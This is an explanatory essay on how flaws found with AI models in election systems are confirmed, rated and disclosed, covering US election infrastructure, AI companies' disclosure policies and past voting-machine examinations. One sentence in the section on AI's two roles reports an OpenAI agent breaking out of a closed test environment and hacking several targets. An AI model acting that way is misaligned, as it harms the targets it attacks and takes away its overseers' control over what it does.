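# Coordinated disclosure of election weaknesses found with AI

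## Election systems and how security flaws are normally disclosed

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling a security flaw in a computer system. The finder privately tells those who can fix it, waits for an agreed or announced period, and then tells the public. Microsoft and Amazon, among many others, accept reports on these terms. Companies that make election systems adopted the practice late, and it suits their products less well than it suits web browsers because of how officials test voting equipment, who runs it, and the harm done when people lose trust in it. AI models can now find such flaws too, so more people can learn of them, and people can also use the same models against voters.

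A flaw here is a specific weakness in software, hardware, configuration or published data that someone, usually the vendor, could correct. The vendor is the company that makes or maintains the system.

### What an election runs on

Even a US voter who fills in a paper ballot by hand depends on "dozens of electronic data systems", in the words of CISA's *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting for America's Election Administrators*. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has coordinated some election disclosures. A registration database lists eligible voters. Poll workers check arrivals against that list on an electronic pollbook, generally a tablet or laptop. Some voters make their choices on a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints the ballot. A scanner then reads the paper ballot and can store a cast vote record, an electronic record of the choices on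 that ballot without the voter's name. Election offices use management software to lay out ballots, program the scanners and add up the totals, and a website publishes unofficial results on election night.

Federal testing covers only some election systems. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) runs certification, the official testing and approval that a voting system, and often each change to it, must pass before use. It tests ballot-marking devices, scanners and management software together, as one voting system, against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. The guidelines don't cover pollbooks, registration systems, online ballot delivery or results reporting, for which the EAC (2025) has a separate, much newer programme. This matters to someone who finds a flaw because the systems outside the guidelines are mostly connected to a network, and vendors can often fix those quickly.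 Vendors design the voting systems that the guidelines cover to stay off the internet.

The market is small, and Election Systems & Software (ES&S) is the largest vendor. The second largest, Liberty Vote, was Dominion Voting Systems until Scott Leiendecker, a former election official, bought it in October 2025. Leiendecker also owns KNOWiNK, the leading maker of pollbooks. Dominion equipment served more than a quarter of registered voters in the November 2024 election, according to Votebeat's *What's next for Liberty Vote, the company formerly known as Dominion?* (2026). A flaw in a single product can therefore affect a large share of the country.

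Authority over that equipment, by contrast, is spread across state and local governments. States choose whether to take part in federal certification, though many require it or require tests in a federally accredited laboratory. Under the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, state officials test a system against their own state's requirements, and state or local officials decide whether it complies with state law and whether to buy it. In New Hampshire, a Ballot Law Commission must sign off on any change to the approved technology. More than 10,000 local jurisdictions run the voting, according to the EAC's *Who Is in Charge of Elections in My State*, and they range from a few hundred registered voters to over five million. Counties are mainly responsible in 36 states, and the county association NACo (2025) says they handle over 100,000 polling places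 and 630,000 poll workers each election cycle. The EAC gives these offices guidance but has no regulatory power over them.

Much of the voting equipment in use is old. The EAC adopted version 2.0 of its guidelines in February 2021, and the first system passed under it in July 2025. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), updated in January, has 88 entries, of which two meet the new version and nearly all the others meet the 2005 version. The list does not count the machines in use, but anyone who examines American voting equipment should expect to find designs built to a twenty-year-old standard.

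In South Africa, by contrast, a single Independent Electoral Commission runs elections for the whole country. Whelan (2026) recounts in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* that, before the 2026 local elections, the commission drew attention to the scale of the cybersecurity risk and members of parliament asked whether its safeguards were adequate. Someone who finds a flaw there has one obvious office to write to, while someone who finds a flaw in an American scanner may have to consider the vendor, the EAC, a dozen state authorities and several hundred counties, none of which can order the rest to act.

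### Secrecy, full publication and coordination

The oldest way to handle a known flaw is to keep it quiet, by telling either nobody or only the vendor, in the hope that attackers will be less likely to learn of it. Vendors may also want to protect trade secrets and avoid bad press. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors since 1988, describes these motives in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The guide adds that some finders are content to notify only the vendor if the vendor can reach every customer.

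That condition looks easier to meet for voting machines than for most software, because the EAC already requires each vendor to name every jurisdiction that uses a certified system. But a warning sent to hundreds of public offices will probably not stay private for long, and the customer list doesn't include the voters, who bear the risk. There is also little evidence on whether keeping flaws secret works, since, as CERT/CC points out, flaws that stay secret are hard to study.

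The opposite practice, full disclosure, is to publish everything about a flaw at once, often including working code that demonstrates the attack. The classic defence is *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. He argues that a flaw mostly hurts a product's users and costs its maker little, so the maker will put off fixing it until publicity makes delay expensive. By his account, vendors at first ignored private reports. When researchers announced flaws without details, vendors called them theoretical and occasionally threatened to sue. Vendors fixed the flaws once researchers published the full details.

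In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tracked how long software vendors took to release patches and compared flaws before and after publication. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. This is good evidence that publicity makes software companies release patches sooner. It applies only partly to voting machines, because a voting-machine vendor that hurries still has to wait for a laboratory and a regulator.

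Full disclosure gives attackers the details of a flaw on the same day as defenders. Coordinated disclosure tries to reduce that risk while keeping pressure on the vendor. The finder tells the vendor first and usually sets a disclosure deadline, a date after which the finder will publish whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC favours this approach, citing earlier research in which neither total secrecy nor instant publication gave the best result for society. Schneier accepts it too, provided the vendor does not get to decide whether the flaw is ever published. He argues that vendors take private reports seriously because they know publication will follow, and that letting them block it would be a return to secrecy.

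### From report to advisory

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the fullest recent description of the ordinary procedure. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and its Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. It is general advice for vendors and does not bind election companies.

Before anyone has found a flaw, the vendor publishes a policy that tells outsiders which systems they may test, how to send a report, and what they must not do, such as copying data or knocking a service offline. The policy should contain a safe harbor, a promise that protects good-faith researchers from being sued or prosecuted (a law can also create one). In the sample wording from CISA and its partners, the vendor promises to treat research within the policy as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The protection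 is limited, because if a third party goes to court, the vendor promises only to make that authorisation known.

The finder then sends a report, which should briefly describe the flaw, include the smallest demonstration that proves it exists, and estimate the harm. The vendor should acknowledge the report within a set time, such as two or three business days, through a channel separate from customer support, whose staff may overlook or leak it.

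Next the vendor checks whether the finding is real and how serious it is. Election cases can easily go wrong at this stage. In the MIT Election Data and Science Lab's outline for election technology, the vendor judges whether a finding counts as a vulnerability given the environment where the machine operates. Election vendors argue that established controls in that environment often reduce the risk from a weakness in an offline machine. CISA and its partners advise vendors not to assume that customers have these controls in place. Both positions are reasonable. Locked storage reduces the danger from a flaw that requires physical access, provided that every county uses it.

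If the flaw is real, the vendor writes a fix or devises a mitigation, which reduces the harm without removing the cause. Ideally, the vendor lets the finder check that the remedy works. The flaw receives a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The vendor and finder agree on a date for the vendor to publish a free advisory, which gives the affected versions, the cause, the severity, any known attacks, the remedy, and credit to the finder if the finder wants it. Fixing a flaw silently is bad practice even when the fix is good, because customers are slower to install an update when they don't know why it matters.

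A finder and a vendor can handle disclosure between themselves, but they often involve a coordinator, an agency or centre such as CISA or CERT/CC that passes reports between finders, vendors and users. A coordinator is most useful when several vendors share a flaw or when the vendor is new to disclosure. CERT/CC has dealt with many such newcomers and compares their reactions to the stages of grief. A coordinator's involvement may also lead vendors to respond faster. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, although CERT may simply have handled the more urgent ones.

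The procedure has worked on a voting system. In 2022 a security researcher reported weaknesses in the Dominion ImageCast X, a touchscreen voting device, to CISA, which drafted an advisory listing nine vulnerabilities. The EAC (2022) learned of the draft on May 27, reviewed it, and endorsed the suggested mitigations, most of which it described as generally accepted good practice. State and local election offices were responsible for carrying them out.

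### How elections differ from ordinary software

American election vendors cannot send a fix to every machine overnight, as a phone maker can with phones. They explained why in the 2019 *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program White Paper*, written through IT-ISAC, an industry group for sharing information about threats. A fix must pass federal testing and then state testing, and then someone has to install it by hand because the machines have no connection to download it. The vendors estimated that retesting takes several weeks at best, and that getting from a finished fix to working machines and trained staff could take a year or more.

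Vendors pay for this process and have reason to exaggerate its burden, but the EAC's records partly support them. Hart InterCivic, another vendor, applied for certification of its Verity Vanguard 1.1 system on August 7, 2025 and received it on June 26, 2026. That was a non-urgent new version of a whole system, but small changes need approval too. In the same month, the EAC approved a new power cord for an ES&S ballot-marking device, in an order that listed 17 certified versions.

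The vendors' white paper overstates the present rules when it says that changing a single byte of trusted software requires retesting. The EAC's current manual allows a shorter route for minor changes, which must leave the counting logic and accuracy alone and take a laboratory less than about 100 hours to review. The laboratory endorses the change and the EAC approves it in writing, with no new round of certification testing. Vendors use this route for software. One of the EAC's *Engineering Change Orders* (2025), approved in July 2023, affected several programs in a Hart system. A narrow security patch could therefore be approved faster than the white paper suggests, though a repair deep in the software could not. The manual also contains an emergency waiver for the last weeks before a vote, but the vendor must show that the system cannot be used in the election without the change, so a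 flaw that officials can work around would be unlikely to qualify.

Election disclosures also face a fixed deadline. When a software company asks a finder for another month, the delay has drawbacks, but the product is in much the same position at the end of it. Election day does not move, and according to the MIT lab, a fix must be developed, certified and delivered to the customer before then. If there isn't enough time, the finder must either publish when nobody has time to respond or keep quiet while people vote on equipment the finder knows to be weak. In 2019, the vendors asked for a standard "go/no-go" window around live elections, which would at least have let both sides plan.

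An approved fix protects nobody until local offices install it. A widely used system may be in hundreds of offices, from large counties with their own security staff to towns where a clerk does everything, and many of them have less federal help than they had two years ago. Some of the people reading an advisory have no technical training, so finders and vendors should write it in terms they can understand. The number of offices is also a reason to avoid long secrecy. CISA and its partners warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, and a great many people in a US election need early warning.

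The last difference from ordinary software is that an election has to produce a result that the losers accept, and news of a flaw can damage that acceptance even if nobody ever exploits it. The vendors write in their white paper that a vulnerability does not mean anyone can change vote totals, but that hostile actors or members of the public may take it that way. They wrote this before the 2020 election, after which Donald Trump and his allies alleged that Dominion machines had deleted or switched votes. No evidence emerged to support the claim, and Fox News later settled Dominion's defamation suit for $787 million. But customers had already cancelled contracts, and a former chief executive said the allegations had put the company into a "death spiral".

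Finders have good reason to say as much about flaws in election systems as about flaws in other software. Vendors who argue for saying less also gain from silence. More importantly, voters who later learn that officials hid a known flaw have more reason for distrust than the flaw itself gave them. Instead of hiding flaws, officials can offer voters a check that does not depend on the software. In 2016 a quarter of all votes went through paperless systems, but now nearly every vote leaves a paper record that people can count by hand, according to the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026). A finder can therefore tell the public more by explaining whether a hand count would expose an attack than by giving a severity score.

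### The two roles of AI

AI's first role here is as a tool for finding weaknesses. A model can read source code or probe a running system, and in some cases it can write a program that exploits the weakness it finds. Whoever directs the model, the weakness is still in a vendor's product, so the procedure described above applies.

AI can also influence voters through conversation or fabricated material, and experimenters have begun to measure how far it can shift political opinions. Evidence that a model can cause this kind of harm, such as changing votes by deception, is a capability finding, and there is no single flaw to patch. The company that runs a model can at least restrict it, but this is not possible for an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies or correct them centrally.

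CERT/CC ran into a milder version of this problem some years ago. It published a notice that machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, could be made to misclassify suitably altered inputs. The staff then could not work out whom to notify. The inventors of the training method had deployed nothing, and there was no list of the products that relied on it. The staff concluded that a disclosure model that assumes a vendor is best placed to fix the problem may not suit some AI problems.

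The first role, finding flaws, changed markedly in 2026. In April Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld it from general release and, under the name Project Glasswing, gave roughly fifty organisations early access so that they could repair their own software. There is some dispute over how large the advance was. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a closed test environment and hacked several targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

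Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, analysts at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, considered the model's implications for elections and warned that such a model could let amateurs do what had previously taken the resources of a state. They nonetheless called this a difference "only in degree", for two reasons. Security experts with access to the model had said that human researchers could have found the same flaws. Election offices had also spent a decade preparing for successful attacks, with backups of registration data, paper pollbooks, spare ballots and paper records of the vote. The analysts asked Anthropic to consider extending Glasswing to the software that elections depend on. By August, according to Whelan, who advises the democracy group CaraDem, no election authority or election vendor had received an invitation. Whelan attributes this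 to the limited revenue that elections bring an AI company, but this is conjecture because Anthropic had given no reason.

The Brennan Center's argument is a good one about whether an attacker could change a result unnoticed, but it is less reassuring about disclosure. Waiting for a vendor makes sense as long as the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. CISA and its partners already caution that a long embargo may not reduce risk, because others can discover the same flaw independently. AI models make that more likely every month, and access to them is widening. In June 2026, as Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A private report therefore gives vendors less of a head start than it used to, while a voting-system vendor may still need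 most of a year to act on the report.

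## Confirming and classifying a finding made with AI

A finder will want to report a flaw quickly, because other people may soon find it with the same models. But the models also produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist, and vendors and election offices lose time on each one. In October 2026 Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The finder therefore has to work out whether the finding is real and what kind it is before writing to anyone.

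### Five kinds of finding

Ordinary coordinated disclosure was designed for a new flaw in a vendor's product. The finder must show that the flaw exists in a named version and that someone in a realistic position, such as a voter, a poll worker or a technician with a key, could exploit it. The vendor writes the fix, and every election office with that version needs it. If the flaw is in an open-source component of the product, its maintainers (the people who look after its code) usually have to fix it first, and the vendor then has to adopt their fix.

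Sometimes the model finds a known flaw that an election system still has because nobody installed the patch. The finder doesn't need to prove the flaw again, but does have to show that the system runs an affected version and that nobody has blocked the attack in some other way. Only the identity of the exposed office is secret, and it may not stay secret for long. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch so fast that defenders should assume almost no delay. An unpatched registration website may therefore be more urgent than a new flaw that only the finder knows about. If the flaw is in a certified voting system, the office may be allowed to run only the old version, in which case the vendor needs the report as much as the office does.

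An insecure local configuration is a mistake by the office that runs the system. The product works as designed, but someone has left a default password in place or connected a machine that should stay offline to a network. The office can often correct this the same day. The finder should read the vendor's manual before reporting the finding. If the manual recommends the insecure setting, other customers probably have it too, and the vendor has to correct the manual or the product.

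Published data can also expose a flaw. Cast vote records carry no names, but their order or details may let someone link a ballot to the person who cast it. The office can take the file down and change the next release, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. A finder should confirm the problem on invented data or volunteers' ballots, because working out how a stranger voted would do the harm the report is meant to prevent.

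A crash can be observed directly, but a capability finding, such as the claim that a model can mislead voters, rests on a comparison between people who talked to the model and people who did not. The finder has to record the exact model and version, the model's instructions and the test conditions, because the result may not hold for the next version.

One session with a model can produce several kinds of finding. A review of a county's registration website, for example, might turn up an outdated library, a weak password and a new bug in the vendor's code. The county can change the password and perhaps update the library, but it cannot repair the vendor's code. A single report sent to everyone would therefore give each recipient details it does not need.

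### Confirming that the flaw is real

A model's explanation of a flaw is not evidence that the flaw exists, so the finder has to reproduce it on a copy that they may lawfully use and that is not connected to a live election. Testing a live system can damage records or interrupt service, and officials watching the network cannot tell the test from an attack. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, a report typically describes and demonstrates the flaw, names the affected versions and, where feasible, includes a packaged test environment so that the recipient can repeat the result. For a voting system, the finder should add the certified version number and the settings, because a county may use a different configuration from the one the finder tested.

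Some methods make reproduction easier than others. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash, so each finding comes with the input that caused it. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects has a false-positive rate near zero, while scanners that rely on an AI agent alone often have a high one.

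Even a genuine crash may not be a security problem. An attacker's input may not normally be able to reach the faulty code, and a maintainer may then reasonably decline to fix it. This question comes up often with voting machines. If a scanner mishandles a malformed ballot-layout file, the flaw matters only if an attacker can get such a file onto the scanner, which depends on who prepares the memory cards and who has the keys to the storeroom.

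Next, a person who understands the system reviews the finding. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme to help open-source projects, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence and compare the finding with the project's documentation, including its description of the attacks the project is meant to resist. They then remove duplicates and reassess the severity. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the firm cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers to do this work for 19 projects. A lone researcher cannot match that, but can ask one colleague to repeat the result from the written instructions alone. For an election system, it also helps to ask someone who has run a polling place, because a security engineer may not know which seals and logs officials actually check.

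### Rating the severity and checking for duplicates

Models tend to overrate the severity of their own findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. A finder who copies the model's rating into a report about a voting machine risks causing a frightening headline that the vendor can truthfully call exaggerated.

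The severity rating for a weakness in an election system should account for what surrounds the software. The finder can ask what access an attacker needs, how many machines one attack would reach, and what would reveal it afterwards. In Nebraska, according to StateTech's *How state and local governments are securing 2026 midterm elections* (2026), vote-counting systems stay disconnected from the web, while voter registration portals are online. The same coding mistake could be moderate in a vote-counting system and critical in a registration portal.

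Paper ballots make a flaw that alters vote totals less severe, provided officials count enough of them to notice the change. They don't help a voter whose registration record is missing or whose ballot is no longer secret. Vendors and finders disagree about how much to trust such safeguards, so the clearest approach is to give two severity ratings, one for the software alone and one that includes the safeguards as counties actually apply them.

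A low rating does not mean the finding can wait indefinitely. Silvanovich points out that severity affects how much harm a flaw would do, but not how likely attackers are to discover it.

The last check is whether somebody else has already found the flaw, which happens often with AI. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that people were already publicly discussing a third of the issues the model found in the kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and a second firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both.

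For voting equipment, the finder should search for the flaw in the CVE catalogue, the vendor's advisories, the EAC's records of changes and any published state examinations. If the flaw is already public, the finder should classify it as a known flaw left unpatched and focus on reporting where it remains. If another finder has reported it privately, the vendor should say so, and the two finders can agree on a disclosure date. A duplicate report also shows that the flaw is not hard to find, which weakens the case for a long wait before disclosure.

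A finder may later need to prove what the original report contained. For this reason, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short string computed from the text that changes if the text is changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that once the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and compare the two. This could help in an election dispute, where the losing side may accuse a researcher of rewriting a finding to suit the result. The hash does not prove the date unless someone independent recorded when it appeared.

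### Anthropic's dashboard

The dashboard that lists those hashes is also the most detailed public record of how confirmation works at scale. It covers flaws that Anthropic's Claude models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the models had produced. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, and 629 of the flaws had a patch.

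Reports reach maintainers by two routes, so the steadily smaller numbers are not stages of a single process. Only 1,862 reports went out after an outside firm had confirmed them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. The 94.2% therefore does not apply to most of the reports that maintainers received.

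It also does not apply to all the candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious and the firms have not reviewed a random sample. The "confirmed" findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. That explains part of the gap between the 6,009 confirmed findings and the 1,862 reported by that route, but Anthropic says that many real bugs remain unreported because nobody has had time to report them. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, after it discovered that many findings it had reported were duplicates and stopped counting them.

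Anthropic says human review limits how many findings it can disclose. After disclosure, the bottleneck is repair. Only about one in eight of the reported flaws had a patch by November. That figure understates how many will eventually be fixed, because some of the reports were only days old. But the proportion was much the same in May, when 75 of 530 serious flaws had patches and Anthropic could still attribute part of the shortfall to it being early. At that time, a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The dashboard also counts a patch once maintainers release it, whether or not users have installed it.

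Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which the company attributes largely to their not depending on volunteers. An election vendor also owns its code, so it might write a fix in days, but it would then face the testing and hand installation that a business patching its own website avoids. Even with access to the best models, state and local governments probably lack the staff and money to fix everything the models find, according to experts cited in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Two confirmed reports would therefore probably help a county more than forty unranked ones.

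### Review, labels and pace

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes how the company tries to avoid flooding people with reports. Each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed. But almost two-thirds of the reports on the dashboard did not go through the outside firms, so an election vendor should not treat the general rule as a guarantee about any particular report. A finder should state who checked the result and how.

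Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI model and states the origin of any suggested fix. This practice is worth copying because a vendor who knows that a model wrote the first draft knows which errors to look for, such as an inflated severity rating or a non-working path to the flaw. The label also lets recipients apply their own rules. Some open-source projects refuse AI-written code, and Google's automated patching service checks for such a rule and withholds its patches where it finds one, as Kilian and Ingram describe.

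Anthropic does not send a large number of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a rate that the maintainers can sustain. This rule does not hold back flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A researcher with forty candidate flaws from a pollbook app could do the same by confirming the worst few, sending those, and telling the vendor how many remain. In return, the vendor should work through them. If an agreement on pace also delays publication of flaws already reported, the vendor gains the control over timing that coordinated disclosure is meant to deny it.

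Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity, but this rule transfers less well to election systems. A voting-machine company might profit from a low rating because its contracts and reputation are at stake, whereas volunteers who run an open-source library seldom do. A finder therefore has good reason to keep a separate rating on record.

### Closed voting software and shared components

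Anthropic's policy covers any open-source software, but closed-source software only where the company has obtained authorisation. Most American voting software is closed-source. Vendors keep the code private and license the product to governments, so a researcher needs access from someone who can lawfully grant it. For example, Defense One (2026) reported that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked a firm called Mojave to examine voting systems.

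Not every company requires permission first. OpenAI's policy covers commercial software without that requirement, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists several reports on Apple products for October 2026. But anyone can buy a Mac and test it at home, while a voting machine usually belongs to a county that will need it again. If an outsider opens the machine without permission, officials may no longer be able to trust it in an election.

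Even researchers who have permission could break an agreement by using AI. If a vendor or state shares source code under a confidentiality agreement, pasting that code into a model that runs on another company's servers could violate it. Researchers should settle in writing beforehand whether this is allowed, or use a model that runs on a computer they control.

Open-source components need no such negotiation, because their licences let anyone copy, run and study them. A researcher can confirm a flaw in an open-source database program or encryption library on a home computer and report it to the maintainers. Election offices benefit indirectly, through software updates. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI* advises them and their vendors to watch closely for updates, since technology companies are using Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws in their own products.

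The researcher cannot use this method to establish whether a particular voting system contains the component, which version it contains, or whether an attacker could reach the faulty part. Only the vendor or an authorised examiner can answer those questions. The researcher should therefore report a flaw in the component, not in voting machines, and ask the vendor about its product.

OpenAI's proposed plan for critical flaws in widely used software offers a way to raise the question early. Maintainers tell some affected organisations about the flaw before the public announcement. They choose these organisations by their role in protecting others, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can keep the flaw secret. According to Zorz, the maintainers make the final decision. Election vendors need longer to prepare than almost anyone, so they have a good claim to early notice if their products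 contain the flawed component.

### How OpenAI's and Google's rules differ

OpenAI and Google both publish rules for flaws that they find in other organisations' software. OpenAI's are stricter about who checks a finding, while Google's Project Zero bases its standard on the quality of the report. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every report that began with an automated system, and a second engineer reviews findings made by people. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero holds itself to high standards of reproducibility, reachability and demonstrated harm, and that vendors may reasonably treat poorer reports differently. Google's engineers also review the patches that its AI agent proposes, but only while that service is in beta.

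They differ much more over publication. OpenAI keeps reports private by default, does not commit to a strict timetable and usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations, such as when attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, regardless of severity or whether a fix exists, and plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It allows few exceptions. Google's company-wide policy gives a vendor that has scheduled a patch up to 14 extra days.

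Project Zero gives the volume of AI findings as one reason for the change. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. Some vendors warned that a harsh deadline would push them to fix the vulnerabilities Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others, so the team chose to shorten the period gradually.

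Google also tells the public sooner that a report exists. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing it. Big Sleep, an AI project that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, joined the trial. This early notice is useful and fairly harmless for a web browser, but news in October that Google had found an undisclosed flaw in a voting machine would encourage people to imagine the worst, and neither the vendor nor the county could answer them without revealing details.

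Both sets of rules would need changes to suit an election. OpenAI's puts too little pressure on a slow vendor, while Project Zero's could allow a flaw to be published months before a certified fix was ready. Both, like Anthropic's, apply to flaws the company itself finds, so a researcher who uses Claude or ChatGPT to examine a pollbook has to choose their own terms and state them in the first message to the vendor.

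## On what terms a voting system can be examined

A researcher who needs a voting machine or its source code usually has to get it from a vendor, a state or a government agency, and accept conditions in return. These may determine who owns the report, when the researcher may publish, and even whether the vendor hears about the flaws. The researcher usually can't renegotiate the conditions after finding something.

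Since 2007 researchers have examined voting systems by at least five routes, and the public has learned much more from some than from others.

| Route | Who controlled publication | How realistic the test was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State commission (California, 2007) | The secretary of state | Systems in use, with source code, but in a laboratory | Serious flaws in all three systems |
| Vendor-hosted event (2023) | Researchers, within each vendor's disclosure policy | New equipment that the vendors chose, for a day and a half | Vendors published their own accounts |
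| Independent testing (DEF CON, since 2017) | Researchers | Real machines, often old, without local safeguards | Frequent public demonstrations |
| Published code (Switzerland, 2019; Australian Capital Territory, 2024) | Researchers, unless they had accepted restrictive terms | Real code, but not the installed system | Flaws affecting both vote counts and ballot secrecy |
| Intelligence commission (Puerto Rico, 2025) | The intelligence office and the White House | A system from an actual election | At least 12 serious known flaws, in a report that stayed unpublished |

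### California's top-to-bottom review

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, used the state's power over certification to open voting systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia to examination. Counties in the state were already using these systems. Matt Bishop of the University of California, Davis, and David Wagner of Berkeley led the work, which took about two months. Some teams attacked the machines while others read the source code, and the two groups could share their findings.

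They defeated the security of all three systems. The code reviewers found that malicious software on one Diebold voting machine could spread to the election office's central computer and from there to other machines. An attacker might therefore need access to only one machine to affect a whole county.

The state published the reports within two weeks of the end of testing. The teams put the details most useful to an attacker in confidential annexes, so voters could read what was wrong without getting instructions for exploiting it. On August 3 Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems, then reapproved them with conditions. For Diebold and Sequoia, the conditions generally limited each polling place to one touchscreen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities. The date mattered because California had a presidential primary in February 2008 and state law required six months' notice of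 such a change.

Vendors and some county officials objected that the testers in the California review had source code, unrestricted access to the machines and no poll workers watching them. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how likely an attack was. But the teams were also short of time, so they probably missed flaws that a patient attacker would have found. The office that commissioned the review could both publish the results and order changes, which was the review's great advantage. It also meant that the review depended on one official, and a secretary of state who disliked the findings could have released much less.

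### The vendors' forum

American vendors first invited researchers in on comparable terms sixteen years later, in September 2023. The election vendors' group at IT-ISAC held the Election Security Research Forum in a laboratory at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. ES&S, Hart InterCivic and Unisyn brought ballot scanners, ballot-marking devices and pollbooks. According to IT-ISAC's *ESRF Event Report* (2024), vendors had never before given researchers full access to modern voting equipment under coordinated disclosure. The researchers signed no non-disclosure agreement, and the vendors offered safe harbor to anyone who followed their disclosure policies.

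Testing lasted a day and a half. The researchers started without passwords, but some vendors later gave them administrator access so that they could imitate a corrupt insider. Some vendors also set machines aside for the researchers to break. This help made the testing more productive, though IT-ISAC accepts that the researchers could not do as much as an adversary with unlimited resources.

The vendors kept considerable control by choosing what to bring, and none of the configurations they brought had yet been used in a live election. This let the companies fix flaws before certification instead of after it, but voters learned little about the equipment they would use in 2024. The event also focused on polling-place equipment, so it revealed little about the management software that lays out ballots and adds up totals.

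An independent advisory board selected the researchers. It did not invite people who had been involved in litigation related to election technology companies, because of possible conflicts of interest. This was understandable, since the pilot depended on nervous vendors taking part. But it probably excluded some of the people who knew voting machines best, because expert witnesses have sometimes examined equipment under court orders that a vendor would never have agreed to.

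IT-ISAC judged the event a success because it built trust between researchers and vendors. Its report describes no individual flaws but links to each vendor's own account. The researchers could still publish, although some policies asked them to hold back an unpatched flaw even after 120 days. Because there was no non-disclosure agreement, a researcher who thinks a vendor's summary is misleading can eventually correct it.

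Trevor Timmons, a member of the advisory board, had attended both this forum and the Voting Village at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. He told SiliconANGLE (2023) that vendors' staff were at MITRE to answer questions as they arose, and that DEF CON was "a more theatrical event".

### Used machines at DEF CON

The Voting Village has run since 2017. Its organisers obtain used voting machines, often from resale sites or government surplus, and let visitors take them apart. A vendor that has not lent the equipment cannot attach conditions to its use, so the researchers decide what to publish, and the vendor may first hear of a flaw in a public talk. Nextgov's *Researchers race to document voting machine vulnerabilities ahead of November* (2024) quotes a forensic examiner at that year's event on its purpose: "We want the public to see this is what the software is".

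The National Association of Secretaries of State complained in 2018 that the village did not reproduce the networks or physical security of a real election. This is true, and visitors with tools and an afternoon to work on a machine have access more like that of a technician, or a thief who gets into a storeroom, than that of a voter in a polling booth. The results are relevant even though the machines are old, because American counties still use a lot of old equipment.

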